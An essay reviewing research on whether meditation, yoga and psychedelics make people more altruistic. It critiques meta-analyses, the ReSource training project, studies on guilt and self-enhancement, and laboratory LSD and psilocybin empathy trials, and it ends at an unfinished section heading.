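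Kreplin and colleagues called the effects limited, mainly because of the quality of the trials. They rated 61% of the trials as weak, a third as moderate and none as strong. In about half, an author had taught the meditation. Only one trial measured participants' expectations. The meditators had much higher expectations than the control group, although nobody had told them that they were meditating. Nearly half the papers reported results that narrowly missed statistical significance, often as support for the hypothesis. One research team called a result marginally significant when it favoured meditation, and on the next page called a result with the same p-value "not significant" when that suited their hypothesis. Luberto and colleagues rated the trials in their own review more favourably, judging many to be at low risk of bias.

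Publication bias probably inflates the averages. Berry and colleagues found that smaller samples tended to produce larger effects, a common sign of such bias. When they added estimates of the missing results, the average fell from 0.43 to 0.32. They also estimated the studies' average statistical power at 31%, which implies that only about three in ten would succeed again if repeated exactly. None of the studies' researchers had registered their plans in advance. *Others in Mind* also found evidence of publication bias, so the true average could be lower than the 0.27 it reported.

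The effect also depended on the kind of help. Berry and colleagues found an average effect of 0.55 for what they called compassionate helping, but only 0.03 for generosity. In 9 of the 13 compassionate helping samples, participants wrote comforting messages, usually emails to a stranger whom other people had excluded. The other four used the chair test or something close to it. The generosity studies mostly used donations and games like the dictator game. Mindfulness may therefore make people more responsive to someone in visible distress without making them more willing to give money.

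Sample size could also explain much of this contrast. The compassionate-helping samples averaged about 90 people, and seven of the 13 came from Berry's own group. The generosity samples averaged more than 230. The three largest samples in the meta-analysis, with 414, 331 and 251 people, all measured generosity, and their effect sizes were −0.14, 0.16 and −0.03. Without equally large studies of compassionate helping, nobody can tell how much of the contrast comes from the kind of help rather than the unreliability of small studies.

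In all three experiments that Valor and colleagues ran, brief loving-kindness meditation, in which people silently wish others well, increased feelings of love more than concentrating on the breath did. Its effects on donations to strangers were mixed. The researchers concluded that such feelings may lead young people to donate but may not be enough to make older adults do so.

Little of this evidence is about lasting change. In 72% of Berry and colleagues' samples, participants meditated once and took the test immediately afterwards. The average effect for longer courses was similar (0.41), but it came from only eight samples and was no longer reliably above zero when any one of certain studies was removed. An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes*, for example, reports that training weakened participants'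 preference for outcomes that benefited others.

### Whether compassion rose only against a waiting list

Kreplin and colleagues' figures do not support their abstract's claim that compassion increased only in trials that compared meditation with a waiting list, not in those with an active control. They took this claimed difference to mean that another activity, such as watching a nature video, might work as well as meditation.

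The average effect on compassion was 0.37 in trials with active controls and 0.36 in trials with waiting lists. These are almost identical, and the active-control figure is the higher one. The difference is in the confidence intervals, the ranges of values that are reasonably compatible with the data. For active controls, the interval ran from −0.04 to 0.78. Because this includes zero, the result was not statistically significant. For waiting lists, the article gives an interval from 0.20 to 0.79, which excludes zero. (The upper limit looks like a misprint for about 0.52, since the article's other intervals for compassion are symmetrical around the estimate.)

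Kreplin and colleagues mistakenly treated a significant result and a non-significant one as evidence of a difference. Results can differ in significance without conflicting. For example, if a poll of 2,000 voters and a poll of 100 voters both put a candidate at 54%, the polls agree, even though only the larger one shows that she is probably ahead. Kreplin and colleagues also tested the difference directly, and the test statistic was 0.006, when it had to exceed 3.84 to be significant.

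In their discussion, they acknowledge that the two effects were similar in size and that the active-control results varied more, but they keep the conclusion. The journal does not appear to have published a correction, and Berry and colleagues later repeated the claim as a finding. In their own analysis, mindfulness had a slightly larger effect against active controls (0.46) than against inactive ones (0.35), although correcting for publication bias reversed the order. Luberto and colleagues also found that the benefits remained in comparisons with active controls.

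Kreplin and colleagues' other well-publicised claim was that compassion rose only when the teacher was a co-author. The effect was 0.42 with a co-author as teacher and 0.26 without, but this difference wasn't statistically significant either (the test statistic was 2.65, below the threshold of 3.84). This gap deserves to be taken more seriously than the other one, because it is larger and Berry and colleagues found a gap in the same direction.

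Kreplin and colleagues were right that the field needs better controls. They describe one researcher who wrote a 71-page manual for a made-up meditation technique and gave it to an assistant who did not know the technique was a placebo. The assistant explained the technique's merits to participants, who then sat in a dark room for 20 minutes twice a day and thought about whatever they liked. This design gives both groups a similar reason to expect benefits.

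Another problem is that several trials counted self-compassion as compassion, using a scale of how kindly people treat themselves as a main outcome. Being gentler with oneself may be valuable, but it does not in itself benefit anyone else. Kreplin and colleagues add that the scale's questions cover the same emotions that the training sets out to produce. The average effect on compassion was 0.43 in questionnaires and 0.27 in behavioural tests. That difference was not statistically significant either, but the combined figure of 0.36 is clearly weaker evidence of kindness to others than it seems.

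### The ReSource project

The ReSource project, the source of Böckler and colleagues' data, was much larger and longer than the experiments on chairs and redistribution. It enrolled 332 adults aged 20 to 55 and trained some of them for nine months. There were three modules of 13 weeks, each with a three-day retreat, weekly two-hour classes and daily practice:

- Presence trained attention. Participants focused on their breath and moved their attention through the body, as in many mindfulness courses.
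- Affect trained care and compassion. Participants practised loving-kindness meditation, and in pairs they described a difficult experience and one they were grateful for while their partner listened.
- Perspective trained understanding of minds. Participants observed their own thoughts, and in pairs they retold a recent event from the viewpoint of one part of their personality while their partner guessed which part it was.

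Two groups of about 80 people each began with Presence. One then took Affect followed by Perspective, and the other took them in the opposite order. A third group of 81, recruited about a year later, took only Affect. Another 90 people took all the tests without training. Böckler and colleagues assigned people so that the groups matched in age, income, IQ, empathy and personality, so this was not a purely random trial. Only 8% of participants dropped out.

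Everyone took tests at the start and near the end of each module. Böckler and colleagues combined the results into three scores. The first score, for altruistic behaviour, came from six tasks. Participants divided money with a stranger in a dictator game, entrusted money to another player, and decided how much of €50 to donate to charities. In a computer maze, they could use up their own keys to clear another player's path. The other two tasks were hypothetical choices about sharing money. The second score measured how much participants paid to punish unfair players. The third came from questionnaires with statements such as "I am available for volunteer activities to help those who are in need".

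The table gives the effect size of each module compared with the change in the untrained group.

| Module | Altruistic behaviour | Self-reported prosocial behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | not significant | 0.27 |
| Affect | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Perspective | not significant | 0.36 |

An effect of 0.30 means that the average person's altruism score rose more during Affect than about 62% of untrained people's scores did. The increase was about the same whether Affect came first, second or last. It was smaller (0.20) when measured against participants' own earlier scores. Spending on punishment fell in every group, including the untrained one, probably because people became familiar with the games.

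This is the best evidence so far that compassion meditation increases altruistic behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the other modules do not. Böckler and colleagues' main analysis compares each module with no training, so concluding that only Affect worked could repeat Kreplin and colleagues' mistake of treating a significant and a non-significant result as different. The direct comparisons between modules are in a supplement, not the main article. The untrained group also had no classes or teachers, and people who had spent three months wishing others well could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see. Böckler and colleagues tried to limit this by making the tests anonymous and computerised and keeping the teachers out of the data collection.

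### Self-reports and behaviour

Participants in the ReSource project described themselves as more prosocial after every module, even the three months of attending to their breath. The increase grew with time, from 0.23 after three months to 0.64 after nine. But how much a participant's self-description changed was almost unrelated to how much their behaviour changed, with a correlation of −0.02.

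Measures of change contain a lot of random error, which pushes correlations towards zero, but this cannot be the whole explanation. Böckler and colleagues also found no significant correlation between self-reported and altruistic scores at any single point in the study, and both scores were fairly stable in the untrained group, so neither was only random error.

Böckler and colleagues suggest that participants may partly have been giving socially desirable answers. Another possibility is that participants became kinder in ways the games could not detect. A father who shouts at his children less often might truthfully report being kinder and still donate the same €10 as before. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to ask people close to the participants, such as their children.

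A questionnaire cannot replace a behavioural test. Luberto and colleagues' averages for self-reports and observed outcomes were almost equal (0.40 and 0.45), but two averages can rise together even if different people account for each rise. *Spreading positive change* (Engert, Klimecki and Kanske, 2023), a review by researchers who study meditation, also warns that self-reports respond to training more readily than behaviour does.

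### Training with and without ethical content

Many modern mindfulness courses leave out the ethical instruction that Buddhist traditions teach alongside meditation. Critics worry that attention can serve any purpose. Kreplin and colleagues cite the example of a sniper who is fully mindful of his body, feelings and intentions as he pulls the trigger.

The meta-analyses are somewhat reassuring. *Others in Mind* found no significant difference between programmes with and without ethical content. Berry and colleagues excluded every programme that taught ethics or compassion and still found a positive average effect. Engert and colleagues concluded that meditation can increase prosocial behaviour without ethical training.

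These results seem to conflict with the ReSource project, in which altruistic behaviour rose after training in care but not significantly after training in attention. Differences in what the studies measured may explain part of the conflict. Most of the ReSource tasks involved money, and Berry and colleagues also found almost no effect of mindfulness on generosity with money. Their positive average came largely from participants writing comforting messages, giving up chairs and retaliating less, which the ReSource altruism score did not include. Timing may also matter, since most of Berry and colleagues' participants took the test immediately after meditating.

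*Others in Mind* found no difference, but this is also limited evidence because the studies it compared varied in their participants, teachers, control groups and tests as well as in their ethical content. With only 24 studies, those other variations could easily hide a moderate difference linked to ethical content. *Others in Mind* did not include the ReSource project.

An experiment that varies only the ethical content is a better test. Berry and colleagues describe one by Chen and Jordan, who compared mindfulness exercises with and without explicit ethical instruction against an active control. Participants who received ethical instruction donated more to charity than the control group, but those who practised mindfulness alone did not. However, participants may also infer from ethical instruction what the researchers want. In another experiment Berry and colleagues mention, hearing the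 language of loving-kindness without practising the meditation made people more sensitive to the imagined pain of others.

Chen and Jordan also found that among people already high in empathy, mindfulness increased donations with or without the ethical instruction. This resembles Harris's account of no-self, in which the effect of a practice depends on what the person already values. Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2025), in *The Moderating Role of Personality*, found that participants prone to anxiety and other negative emotions showed greater prosocial gains when a mindfulness programme included both ethical and "wisdom-based" practices. Ethical content may therefore make a large difference to some participants and little to others, which an average would not reveal.

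## Studies in which meditation lowered concern for others or raised self-regard

Meditation seems to increase helping on average, but several teams have reported that mindfulness meditation reduced it in particular groups or situations, and others have found that yoga and meditation raise people's opinions of themselves. Most of the helping studies used exercises in which people attend to their own breath. These exercises are very different from ego dissolution and may even increase self-focus, so the studies are better evidence about whether meditation makes people kinder than about whether losing the sense of self does.

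### Independent and interdependent people

In two experiments published as *Minding Your Own Business?* (2021), the psychologist Michael Poulin and his colleagues tested their idea that the effect of mindfulness depends on how people define themselves. People with an independent self-construal think of themselves mainly as separate individuals ("I am smart"), while people with an interdependent self-construal think more of their relationships and groups ("I am a daughter").

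In the first, 366 students at the University at Buffalo listened to a 15-minute recording that told them either to observe their breath or to let their minds wander. The researchers called both exercises meditation, which made mind-wandering a good active control. The students then read a newspaper article about a local charity for poor and homeless people, and could stay behind to stuff envelopes with letters asking the university's alumni for donations. Most (84%) helped, and one stuffed 158 envelopes.

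Among students with a relatively independent self-construal, those who had practised mindfulness stuffed 15% fewer envelopes than those whose minds had wandered. Among relatively interdependent students, the mindfulness group stuffed 17% more. Mindfulness did not affect how much compassion either kind of student reported. The researchers had designed the experiment to test mindfulness in general, and decided only afterwards to compare the two kinds of student, whom they classified using questionnaires from the start of term.

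The second experiment tried to change how people saw themselves. Another 325 students, taking part online, clicked on all the pronouns in a paragraph about a trip to the city, which was written with either "I" or "we" throughout. They then heard one of the same two recordings and could sign up for hour-long slots to chat with potential donors. Mindfulness seemed to make students in the "I" group less likely to volunteer and students in the "we" group more likely. *Mindfulness meditation can increase selfishness and reduce generosity* (Poulin, 2021) reports a 33% fall and a 40% rise. The 33% looks like a mistake, since the paper's odds ratio is 0.77, a fall of 23%. Both percentages also describe odds, and the share of students who volunteered changed by less.

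The statistics in *Minding Your Own Business?* make both results look much more certain than they are. In the second experiment, only about 30% of the 325 students volunteered. With so few people in four groups, the standard error of the key comparison (the typical size of its random error) should be about 0.48, but the paper's figures imply 0.03. The researchers adjusted for whether students took part in the spring or summer term, using a method that is unreliable with only two terms. With the ordinary standard error, the difference between the "I" and "we" groups would not be statistically significant.

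The first experiment has a similar problem. Its analysis used Poisson regression, which assumes that counts vary only modestly around their average. But 16% of participants stuffed no envelopes while others stuffed dozens, which is far more variation than the method assumes. The paper describes no correction for this, so its confidence intervals are probably far too narrow. The idea may still be right, but these two experiments are weak evidence for it.

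No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. The closest thing to a replication is a study from the same laboratory, *Trait Mindfulness and Prosocial Behavior* (Poulin, Ministero and colleagues, 2025), which gave 149 students the envelope task but no meditation, and used questionnaires to measure how mindful they usually were. Among students who identified strongly with their groups, those who were more mindful helped more, by about nine envelopes for each point on the mindfulness scale, according to Dolan (2025), in *Mindfulness boosts generosity only for group-oriented individuals*. More mindful students helped less if they identified weakly with groups.

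This study cannot show that mindfulness caused anything, and the researchers had not registered their plans in advance. They measured independence and interdependence in several ways, and Poulin told Dolan that he was a little surprised by which measures mattered most. When researchers can divide people up in many ways, some of those divisions will seem to matter by chance, although the team did correct for multiple comparisons.

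*When it really counts* (Schindler and Pfattheicher, 2021), a much larger project with 1,240 people in four samples, found no link between how mindful people were and how much they donated to charity or how generously they behaved in an economic game played for real money. Mindfulness could have no effect on generosity, or it could have opposite effects in independent and interdependent people that cancel out.

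### Guilt and making amends

If losing the sense of self weakens morality, it might do the most damage when people have to recognise a wrong as their own. Hafenbrack, LaPalme and Solal (2022), in *Mindfulness meditation reduces guilt and prosocial reparation*, tested something close to this in eight experiments on guilt, with more than 1,400 participants. Guilt is unpleasant but often leads people to apologise or make amends.

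In the first experiment described in the Foster School of Business's *Got Guilt?*, participants wrote about either something that had made them feel guilty or the previous day. Those who then listened to a recording that guided them to focus on the physical sensations of breathing felt less guilty than those who heard a different recording.

In a later experiment, participants divided an imaginary $100 between a birthday gift for someone they had wronged, a charity for flood victims in Africa, and themselves. Those who had meditated gave about 17% less to the person they had wronged, according to the University of Washington's *Mindfulness meditation can reduce guilt, leading to unintended negative social consequences* (2022). If the others gave $40, for example, the meditators would have given about $33. The drop in guilt statistically explained the difference.

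The participants gave up no real money in this task, and people may find it easier to be stingy, or generous, with an imaginary $100 than with their own money. The experiments also measured what people were willing to do shortly after meditating. Someone who feels calmer that night might still ring the next day to apologise to a friend he had insulted, and might apologise better because he isn't desperate to feel forgiven.

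Still, the random assignment makes this good evidence that a short breathing exercise can reduce guilt and, at least briefly, the wish to make amends. It does not show that meditators are generally less helpful. Hafenbrack had co-written a 2020 paper reporting that mindfulness increased prosocial behaviour. The two findings are compatible if mindfulness reduces helping mainly when people would have helped out of guilt. Schindler and Pfattheicher also tested whether making some participants feel guilty changed the link between mindfulness and generosity, but their results were inconclusive.

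The type of meditation seems to matter. PsyPost's *Mindfulness meditation reduces prosocial reparative behaviors* (2022) reports that, in the final experiment, people were more willing to make amends and less focused on themselves after loving-kindness meditation than after breath-focused meditation. Hafenbrack's explanation is that focusing on the breath calms people by directing their attention to their own sensations, thoughts and emotions. INSEAD Knowledge's *Meditating away guilty conscience* adds that loving-kindness meditation also relieves stress but increases feelings of love and attention to others. This agrees with the ReSource project, where altruistic behaviour rose reliably only after training in care.

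### Choosing money over lower emissions

These experiments used single sessions of meditation, but the 2024 trial *Mindfulness training reduces the preference for proenvironmental outcomes* lasted 31 days. Its 82 participants, young adults in Munich with no recent mindfulness experience, spent 15 minutes a day on an online course about either mindfulness or sleep, diet and stress. The researchers had registered their prediction that mindfulness would make people choose more environmentally friendly options.

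In the main test, participants made 100 choices between money for themselves, from €1 to €10, and a larger cut in carbon dioxide emissions. The researchers picked one of the choices at random and carried it out. If it involved a cut in emissions, they bought emission certificates for that amount and destroyed them so that no company could use them.

The mindfulness group chose the environmental option less often after the course than before, while the control group hardly changed. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (*p* = 0.019) and corresponds to roughly a halving of the odds of choosing that option. Neither course affected scores on a questionnaire about environmental attitudes.

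But in the other behavioural test, participants decided how much of €10 to give to each of four environmental organisations, including the WWF, and mindfulness made no difference. The researchers suggest that four donations may have been too few to detect an effect. That is possible, but it is odd for people to care less about emissions, contrary to the prediction, and give just as much to environmental charities.

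The claim that mindfulness also weakened prosocial preferences has less support. Participants chose between receiving €5 to €10 alone and receiving €5 while another person, anyone from a close relative to a stranger, also received €5. The courses had no detectable effect on these choices (*p* > 0.94). The evidence of greater selfishness is that people took longer over generous choices relative to selfish ones after mindfulness training, though the difference from the control group narrowly missed significance.

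The researchers also fitted a model that treats a decision as a gradual build-up of evidence from a starting point between the two options. In the mindfulness group, the estimated starting point moved towards the selfish option. They had not preregistered this analysis. A participant who hesitates slightly longer before sharing the money still shares it, so this part of the trial is best read as finding no change in prosocial behaviour.

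### Yoga, meditation and self-enhancement

The psychologist Jochen Gebauer and his colleagues expected yoga and meditation to boost the ego, although many teachers say these practices quiet it. They reasoned that practising something makes it more important to people, and that people tend to overrate themselves in whatever they consider important, a tendency psychologists call self-enhancement.

*Yoga and Meditation Boost Self-Enhancement* (Gebauer and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments. The first followed 93 students at eight yoga schools in Germany for 15 weeks. The students answered the same questions right after some of their 90-minute classes and at other times when they had done no yoga for at least 24 hours. For some questions, they compared themselves with the average person in their class, for instance at focusing mindfully on the exercises. Others measured communal narcissism,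 an inflated view of one's own goodness, with statements such as "I am the most caring person in my social surrounding". Another statement was that the student would make the world peaceful and just.

| Measure | Difference after yoga, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Rating oneself above the class average | 0.15 |
| Communal narcissism | 0.21 |
| Self-esteem | 0.29 |

All three effects are small. Students rated themselves above average even without a recent class (6.95 on a scale where 6 was average), and yoga raised their ratings further. Years of practice made no significant difference, so the results do not appear to come only from beginners. Yoga raised students' opinion of their own kindness and skill but did not affect ordinary narcissism, which the researchers measured with statements such as "I like having authority over people".

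The second experiment followed 162 experienced meditators over four weeks and compared their answers after a guided loving-kindness meditation with their answers when they had not just meditated. Scientific American's *The Science of Spiritual Narcissism* reports that one question asked how free from envy they were compared with the average participant. Self-enhancement was again higher after meditation, and participants whose self-enhancement rose also tended to report greater well-being.

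Two other tests in that experiment relied less on people's opinions of themselves, and neither showed a significant effect. In one, participants rated how familiar they were with several kinds of meditation, including "vipannana meditation", which does not exist. Meditating did not make them significantly more likely to claim knowledge of it. The other test compared how well people recognised emotions with how well they thought they had done. Gebauer and colleagues warn that both tests were new and not very reliable, so these results are only weak evidence that meditation had no effect.

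The experiments compared people with themselves, so the results can't be explained by conceited people being more likely to take up yoga. They are reasonable evidence that a session temporarily raises self-regard. But the comparison was with not having done yoga or meditated, so a good dance class might have raised self-esteem too.

In *Mind-Body Practices and Self-Enhancement*, Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues repeated both experiments in Canada in 2021, in preregistered studies of 97 yoga students and 300 university students. Self-enhancement rose again, but they did not clearly replicate the finding Gebauer used to explain the effect, that practice made yoga or meditation more central to people's identity. FORRT's replication database entry, *Mind-Body Practices and the Self*, lists the outcome as mixed.

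None of these experiments measured how participants treated other people. Gebauer regards slight overconfidence as healthy, and says in the Association for Psychological Science's *Yoga and Meditation May Enhance, Not Diminish, Our Sense of Self* that it gives people energy and optimism. The findings matter more for how far researchers can trust questionnaires about kindness. After a 90-minute yoga class, students agreed more strongly that they were the most caring person they knew, though a single class could not have made that true. If meditation generally inflates such answers, that would help explain why ReSource participants described themselves as increasingly prosocial while their self-reports were almost unrelated to their behaviour.

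### Spiritual superiority

The psychologists Roos Vonk and Anouk Visser studied a more lasting form of self-regard, the belief that one is spiritually ahead of other people. They interviewed psychologists, spiritual trainers and members of the public, and turned their descriptions into six statements. These included "I am more aware of what is between heaven and earth than most people" and a statement that the world would improve if other people shared the respondent's insights.

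For *An Exploration of Spiritual Superiority*, Vonk and Visser (2021) gave these statements to three Dutch samples of 533, 2,223 and 965 people. The first sample came from mindfulness schools and from schools of "energetic" training, which teach skills such as reading auras. The other two were readers of a popular psychology magazine, including some with no spiritual training.

People with energetic training had the highest scores in all three studies. They rated themselves higher than the mindfulness students did on qualities that mindfulness schools teach, such as being in touch with one's body. Across the samples, feelings of spiritual superiority correlated more strongly with communal narcissism than with self-esteem.

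These studies do not establish causation. In *Fine line between spirituality and narcissism*, an essay for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Vonk acknowledges that energetic schools may attract people who already think they have special powers. She suspects that the training then adds to their confidence because nothing in it would show them that they cannot read auras, whereas beginners at chess soon learn their limits by losing games. Vonk also notes that mindfulness courses usually warn students about spiritual pride, which may be one reason the mindfulness students had lower scores.

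### Spiritual bypassing

Spiritual bypassing is the use of spiritual ideas or practices to avoid emotional problems or moral obligations. The American psychotherapist and Buddhist practitioner John Welwood introduced the term in the 1980s after noticing that people in his own community used meditation to avoid old emotional wounds and ordinary difficulties. He thought their practice had some value, but that insight into the nature of the self can leave someone's fear of intimacy or resentment of a parent unchanged.

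Suppose Tom borrowed £2,000 from his sister three years ago and hasn't repaid it. When she mentions it he feels ashamed, so he meditates until the shame passes. Then he gently tells her that money is an illusion and that her anger is only hurting herself. Tom feels peaceful and may sincerely believe he has grown, but he still owes her the money. Followers of a teacher accused of misconduct can use similar language to dismiss the complaints.

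Tom's calm could also be equanimity, a steadiness through pleasant and unpleasant events that Buddhist traditions regard as an achievement. Someone with equanimity might sound just like him, so what he does next is better evidence than how he feels. If he can hear his sister out, admit that he has treated her badly and start paying her £50 a month, then his calm has probably helped him. It would also be useful to know whether he is as relaxed about money that other people owe him.

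In 2017 Fox, Cashwell and Picciotto published the Spiritual Bypass Scale, a 13-item questionnaire. Some items cover the avoidance of psychological problems, and the rest cover "spiritualizing", the habit of explaining ordinary difficulties in spiritual terms. A standard measure lets researchers compare groups, but spiritual bypass is hard to measure with any questionnaire. Tom doesn't think he is avoiding anything, and the better his avoidance works, the less of it he will report, so researchers would learn more by asking the sister. The questionnaire may also misjudge a devout woman who explains every setback spiritually but still faces her feelings and pays her debts.

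The experiments on guilt come closest to testing the idea. Participants felt better after a breathing exercise and became less willing to make amends, which is roughly what happened to Tom. But the researchers chose the exercise, so most participants were presumably not using meditation to escape anything, and the experiments show that bypassing could easily happen by accident.

### Does mindfulness amplify existing aims?

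Poulin explains his results by proposing that mindfulness makes people more aware of themselves and therefore more likely to act on the aims they already have. It would make someone who wants to help others more helpful, and someone who wants to get ahead more single-minded about it. This amplification hypothesis would explain why studies get different results, and it resembles Harris's account of no-self.

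*Higher mindfulness and lower self-absorption predict greater compassion within romantic relationships* also suggests that mindfulness may bring people's behaviour closer to their priorities. Guo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Mindfulness may be associated with less prosocial engagement among high intelligence individuals*, cite a study in which mindfulness training increased helping more among people who saw being moral as central to their identity. Chen and Jordan's finding about highly empathetic people is consistent with this.

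The Munich trial does not support the hypothesis that mindfulness amplifies existing aims. If it did, the participants who had cared most about emissions at the start should have become more likely to choose the environmental option, and those who preferred money should have become less likely to choose it. Instead, choices shifted towards money, and participants' earlier preferences made no significant difference to the shift. With 82 people, however, the trial could have missed a moderate effect of earlier preferences.

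Guo and colleagues gave questionnaires to 759 Chinese students and found that the link between empathy and helping was about half as strong among the more mindful students, which is closer to the opposite of amplification. But the more mindful students reported more helping overall (*r* = 0.38). Many of them may have been near the top of the helping scale, which would leave little room for empathy to make a difference.

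A rival explanation is that mindfulness weakens unpleasant feelings, and the result depends on what those feelings would have led people to do. Guilt leads people to repair damage, so people who feel less of it make fewer amends. Distress at another person's pain can make people look away, so reducing it may make them more likely to help, as Weng's compassion training suggested. This explains the guilt experiments better than amplification does, because people who wrong a friend usually already want to put things right. The rival explanation is harder to apply to Poulin's first experiment, where the same recording seemed to have opposite effects on two kinds of student who had read the same article. The Munich researchers suggest that reduced guilt might explain their result too, but they did not measure guilt, and the course had no significant effect on participants' moods.

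Guo and colleagues suggest that mindfulness could also reduce people's motivation to change anything at all, because it teaches them to accept the present moment. If so, it should reduce helping fairly generally, but the average results contradict this. *The impact of mindfulness meditation on social and moral behavior* raises the possibility that mindfulness makes money less attractive, so meditators might give more away without caring more about anyone. In Munich, though, mindfulness made people choose money more often.

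Of these explanations, the one about unpleasant feelings has the best support, because the guilt experiments randomly assigned people to meditate and measured their guilt. Amplification is plausible but unproven. To compare the two, researchers could measure people's aims before a meditation course and then give everyone one task in which guilt motivates helping and another in which sympathy does.

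### Longer practice and its ethical setting

Fifteen minutes of breathing is hardly meditation practice, and Poulin and his colleagues say that longer training might have different effects. But most of the samples in Berry's meta-analysis also meditated only once, so dismissing the unfavourable studies as too short would mean discounting much of the favourable evidence as well. The objection also does not apply to the Munich course, which lasted a month, or to Gebauer's second sample, which consisted of experienced meditators.

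The participants are also unrepresentative. Poulin's were American undergraduates aged about 19, and Dolan quotes him as saying that older adults or people in other cultures could respond differently. His theory implies that mindfulness should do more good in societies where people think of themselves mainly as members of families and groups, but nobody has yet run his experiments in such a society.

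The most serious reply is that these studies removed mindfulness from the ethical teaching that used to accompany it. Poulin agrees. He compares secular mindfulness to Japanese broth made with American water, citing a chef who travels with water from Japan because local water spoils the flavour. The Munich researchers likewise note that most of their exercises concerned participants' own bodies and thoughts, with only a few sessions of loving-kindness, and recommend adding more social content.

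Loving-kindness meditation did not reduce people's interest in making amends the way breath-focused meditation did. But Gebauer's second experiment also used loving-kindness meditation, and there it made people more impressed with themselves. Directing attention towards other people may therefore preserve their interest in making amends without reducing spiritual pride. Buddhist traditions have long warned students about that pride. The Tibetan teacher Chögyam Trungpa, quoted in Scientific American, wrote that people can believe they are developing spiritually while using spiritual techniques to strengthen their egocentricity.

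## Controlled experiments with psychedelics

A strong dose of a psychedelic often dissolves a person's sense of self, which the breathing exercises in most meditation experiments rarely do. Researchers can also randomly assign who takes the drug and when. Drug experiments are therefore the most direct test of whether ego dissolution makes people kinder. However, few of them have measured kindness that requires giving something up, and participants can usually tell whether they have taken the drug.

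### How psychedelics alter the sense of self

The main evidence that classic psychedelics work through the serotonin 2A receptor comes from ketanserin, a drug that blocks this receptor. Ketanserin removes almost all the subjective effects of psilocybin, LSD and DMT, according to *Classic Psychedelic Drugs* (Vollenweider and Smallridge, 2022).

It is less clear how activating a receptor leads to ego dissolution. *What fMRI studies say about the nature of the psychedelic effect*, a 2025 review, reports that people who describe more ego dissolution tend to show weaker communication between the brain's two hemispheres and within some of its networks. These are correlations with what people say after the scan, so they do not show which brain changes, if any, cause the experience.

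The 2026 study *Psychedelics align brain activity with context* includes accounts from first-time users who took psilocybin inside a brain scanner. One described losing "the plot of who I was, where I was", and another described melding with the machine, the floor and the walls.

The ego dissolution that higher doses produce can be unpleasant. Many laboratories use a questionnaire with separate scores for "oceanic boundlessness", which covers blissful self-loss, oneness and insight, and "anxious ego dissolution", which covers disordered thinking and fear of losing control. Vollenweider and Smallridge describe a study in which oceanic boundlessness increased as the dose of LSD rose from 25 to 100 micrograms (µg) but not beyond, while anxious ego dissolution increased substantially at 200 µg. Impersonal laboratory surroundings also make anxious reactions more likely, so experiments may not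 produce the same experience as a ceremony or a retreat.

### Why participants know what they took

In a blinded trial, participants do not know whether they have received the drug or a placebo. Unblinding occurs when they work it out. In *LSD Acutely Impairs Fear Recognition and Enhances Emotional Empathy and Sociality* (2016), Dolder, Schmid and colleagues asked participants to rate the strength of any drug effect they felt from 0 to 100. The average peak rating was 88 after 100 µg of LSD, 97 after 200 µg, and below 1 after a placebo. With a gap that large, almost all participants must have known whether they had taken LSD.

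Expectations can then influence what participants feel and report, and people who receive the placebo may be disappointed. *The effects of psilocybin on cognitive and emotional functions in healthy participants* (Rucker, Marwood and colleagues, 2022) describes a London trial in which volunteers lay in bed for most of a day, usually with eyeshades and earphones. Positive mood fell by about 5 points in the placebo group but not in the psilocybin groups. A difference between such groups may partly reflect how boring the placebo session was.

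Researchers have tried several ways to limit the influence of participants' expectations. In *Human brain changes after first psilocybin use* (2026), 28 people took 1 mg of psilocybin, too little to cause a trip, and then 25 mg a month later. The researchers told them only that both sessions would involve some dose up to 25 mg. This probably made people's expectations more similar before each session, but everyone took the doses in the same order, so the passage of time could also explain any change. Another approach is to give the comparison group a different drug with noticeable effects, such as a stimulant.

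Unblinding would matter less if participants did not know anyone was testing their kindness, as in the experiment where a woman on crutches needed a chair. The laboratory psychedelic experiments described below used photographs, money games and questionnaires, which participants knew were part of the study.

### Sharing feelings and recognising them

Emotional empathy is being moved by another person's feelings, and cognitive empathy is being able to identify them correctly. The Multifaceted Empathy Test measures both with 40 photographs of people in emotional situations. Participants pick the person's mental state from four options, then rate how much they feel for the person and how emotionally aroused the scene makes them. They may be less likely to give flattering answers on the arousal rating, called implicit empathy, because it does not mention sympathy.

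Dolder and colleagues gave LSD to 40 healthy adults, 29 of whom had never taken a hallucinogen. Twenty-four took 100 µg and 16 took 200 µg, and everyone took a placebo on another day. The participants did the tests five to eight hours after taking the drug, because they could not have concentrated when its effects peaked.

LSD increased emotional empathy, though only the 200 µg group showed a significant increase when analysed separately. The effect was clear for photographs of happy situations but did not reach significance for unhappy ones. Cognitive empathy fell at both doses, and in another test participants became worse at recognising fear in faces. A person in this state might feel great warmth towards a frightened friend without noticing her fear.

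In *Effect of Psilocybin on Empathy and Moral Decision-Making*, Pokorny, Preller and colleagues (2017) gave the same test to 32 healthy people. Psilocybin at 0.215 mg per kilogram, or about 15 mg for someone weighing 70 kg, similarly increased emotional empathy but did not change cognitive empathy. *Catalyst for change*, a later review, rated the study as having "some concerns" about bias. *Effects of LSD, DMT and psilocybin on cognitive and psychological functions*, a 2025 thesis that reviewed 30 placebo-controlled studies, reports the same general pattern.

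The effect sometimes outlasts the drug. In the placebo-controlled trial *Psilocybin increases emotional empathy in patients with major depression*, patients who had taken psilocybin said they felt more for people in photographs than those given placebo did. The difference was largest after eight days (*d* = 0.66) and still present after two weeks. Arousal ratings and cognitive empathy did not change significantly in the psilocybin group.

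Results for ayahuasca, a brew that contains DMT, are less consistent. *The Psychedelic Future of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Treatment* describes a placebo-controlled study in which a ceremony increased emotional empathy for negative scenes and another trial in which emotional empathy did not rise until a week later.

There is little sign that ego dissolution caused these increases. Pokorny and colleagues found that the rise in implicit empathy was predicted by how much psilocybin changed the meaning of what people perceived, as when an ordinary object seems full of significance. Dolder and colleagues found more empathy for people in happy situations among participants who felt closer to others (*r* = 0.35) or more trusting (*r* = 0.47), but did not report whether ego dissolution predicted it.

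*Role of the 5-HT2A Receptor in Acute Effects of LSD on Empathy* reports the most informative experiment on this point. Sixteen people took several doses of LSD and, on another day, 200 µg of LSD after ketanserin. Ketanserin did not reduce the increase in emotional empathy, although it normally blocks almost all of a psychedelic's subjective effects. LSD may therefore increase empathy scores even when people have little or no ego dissolution. With only 16 participants, though, the researchers could have missed a modest reduction.

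### Sharing money and accepting unfair offers

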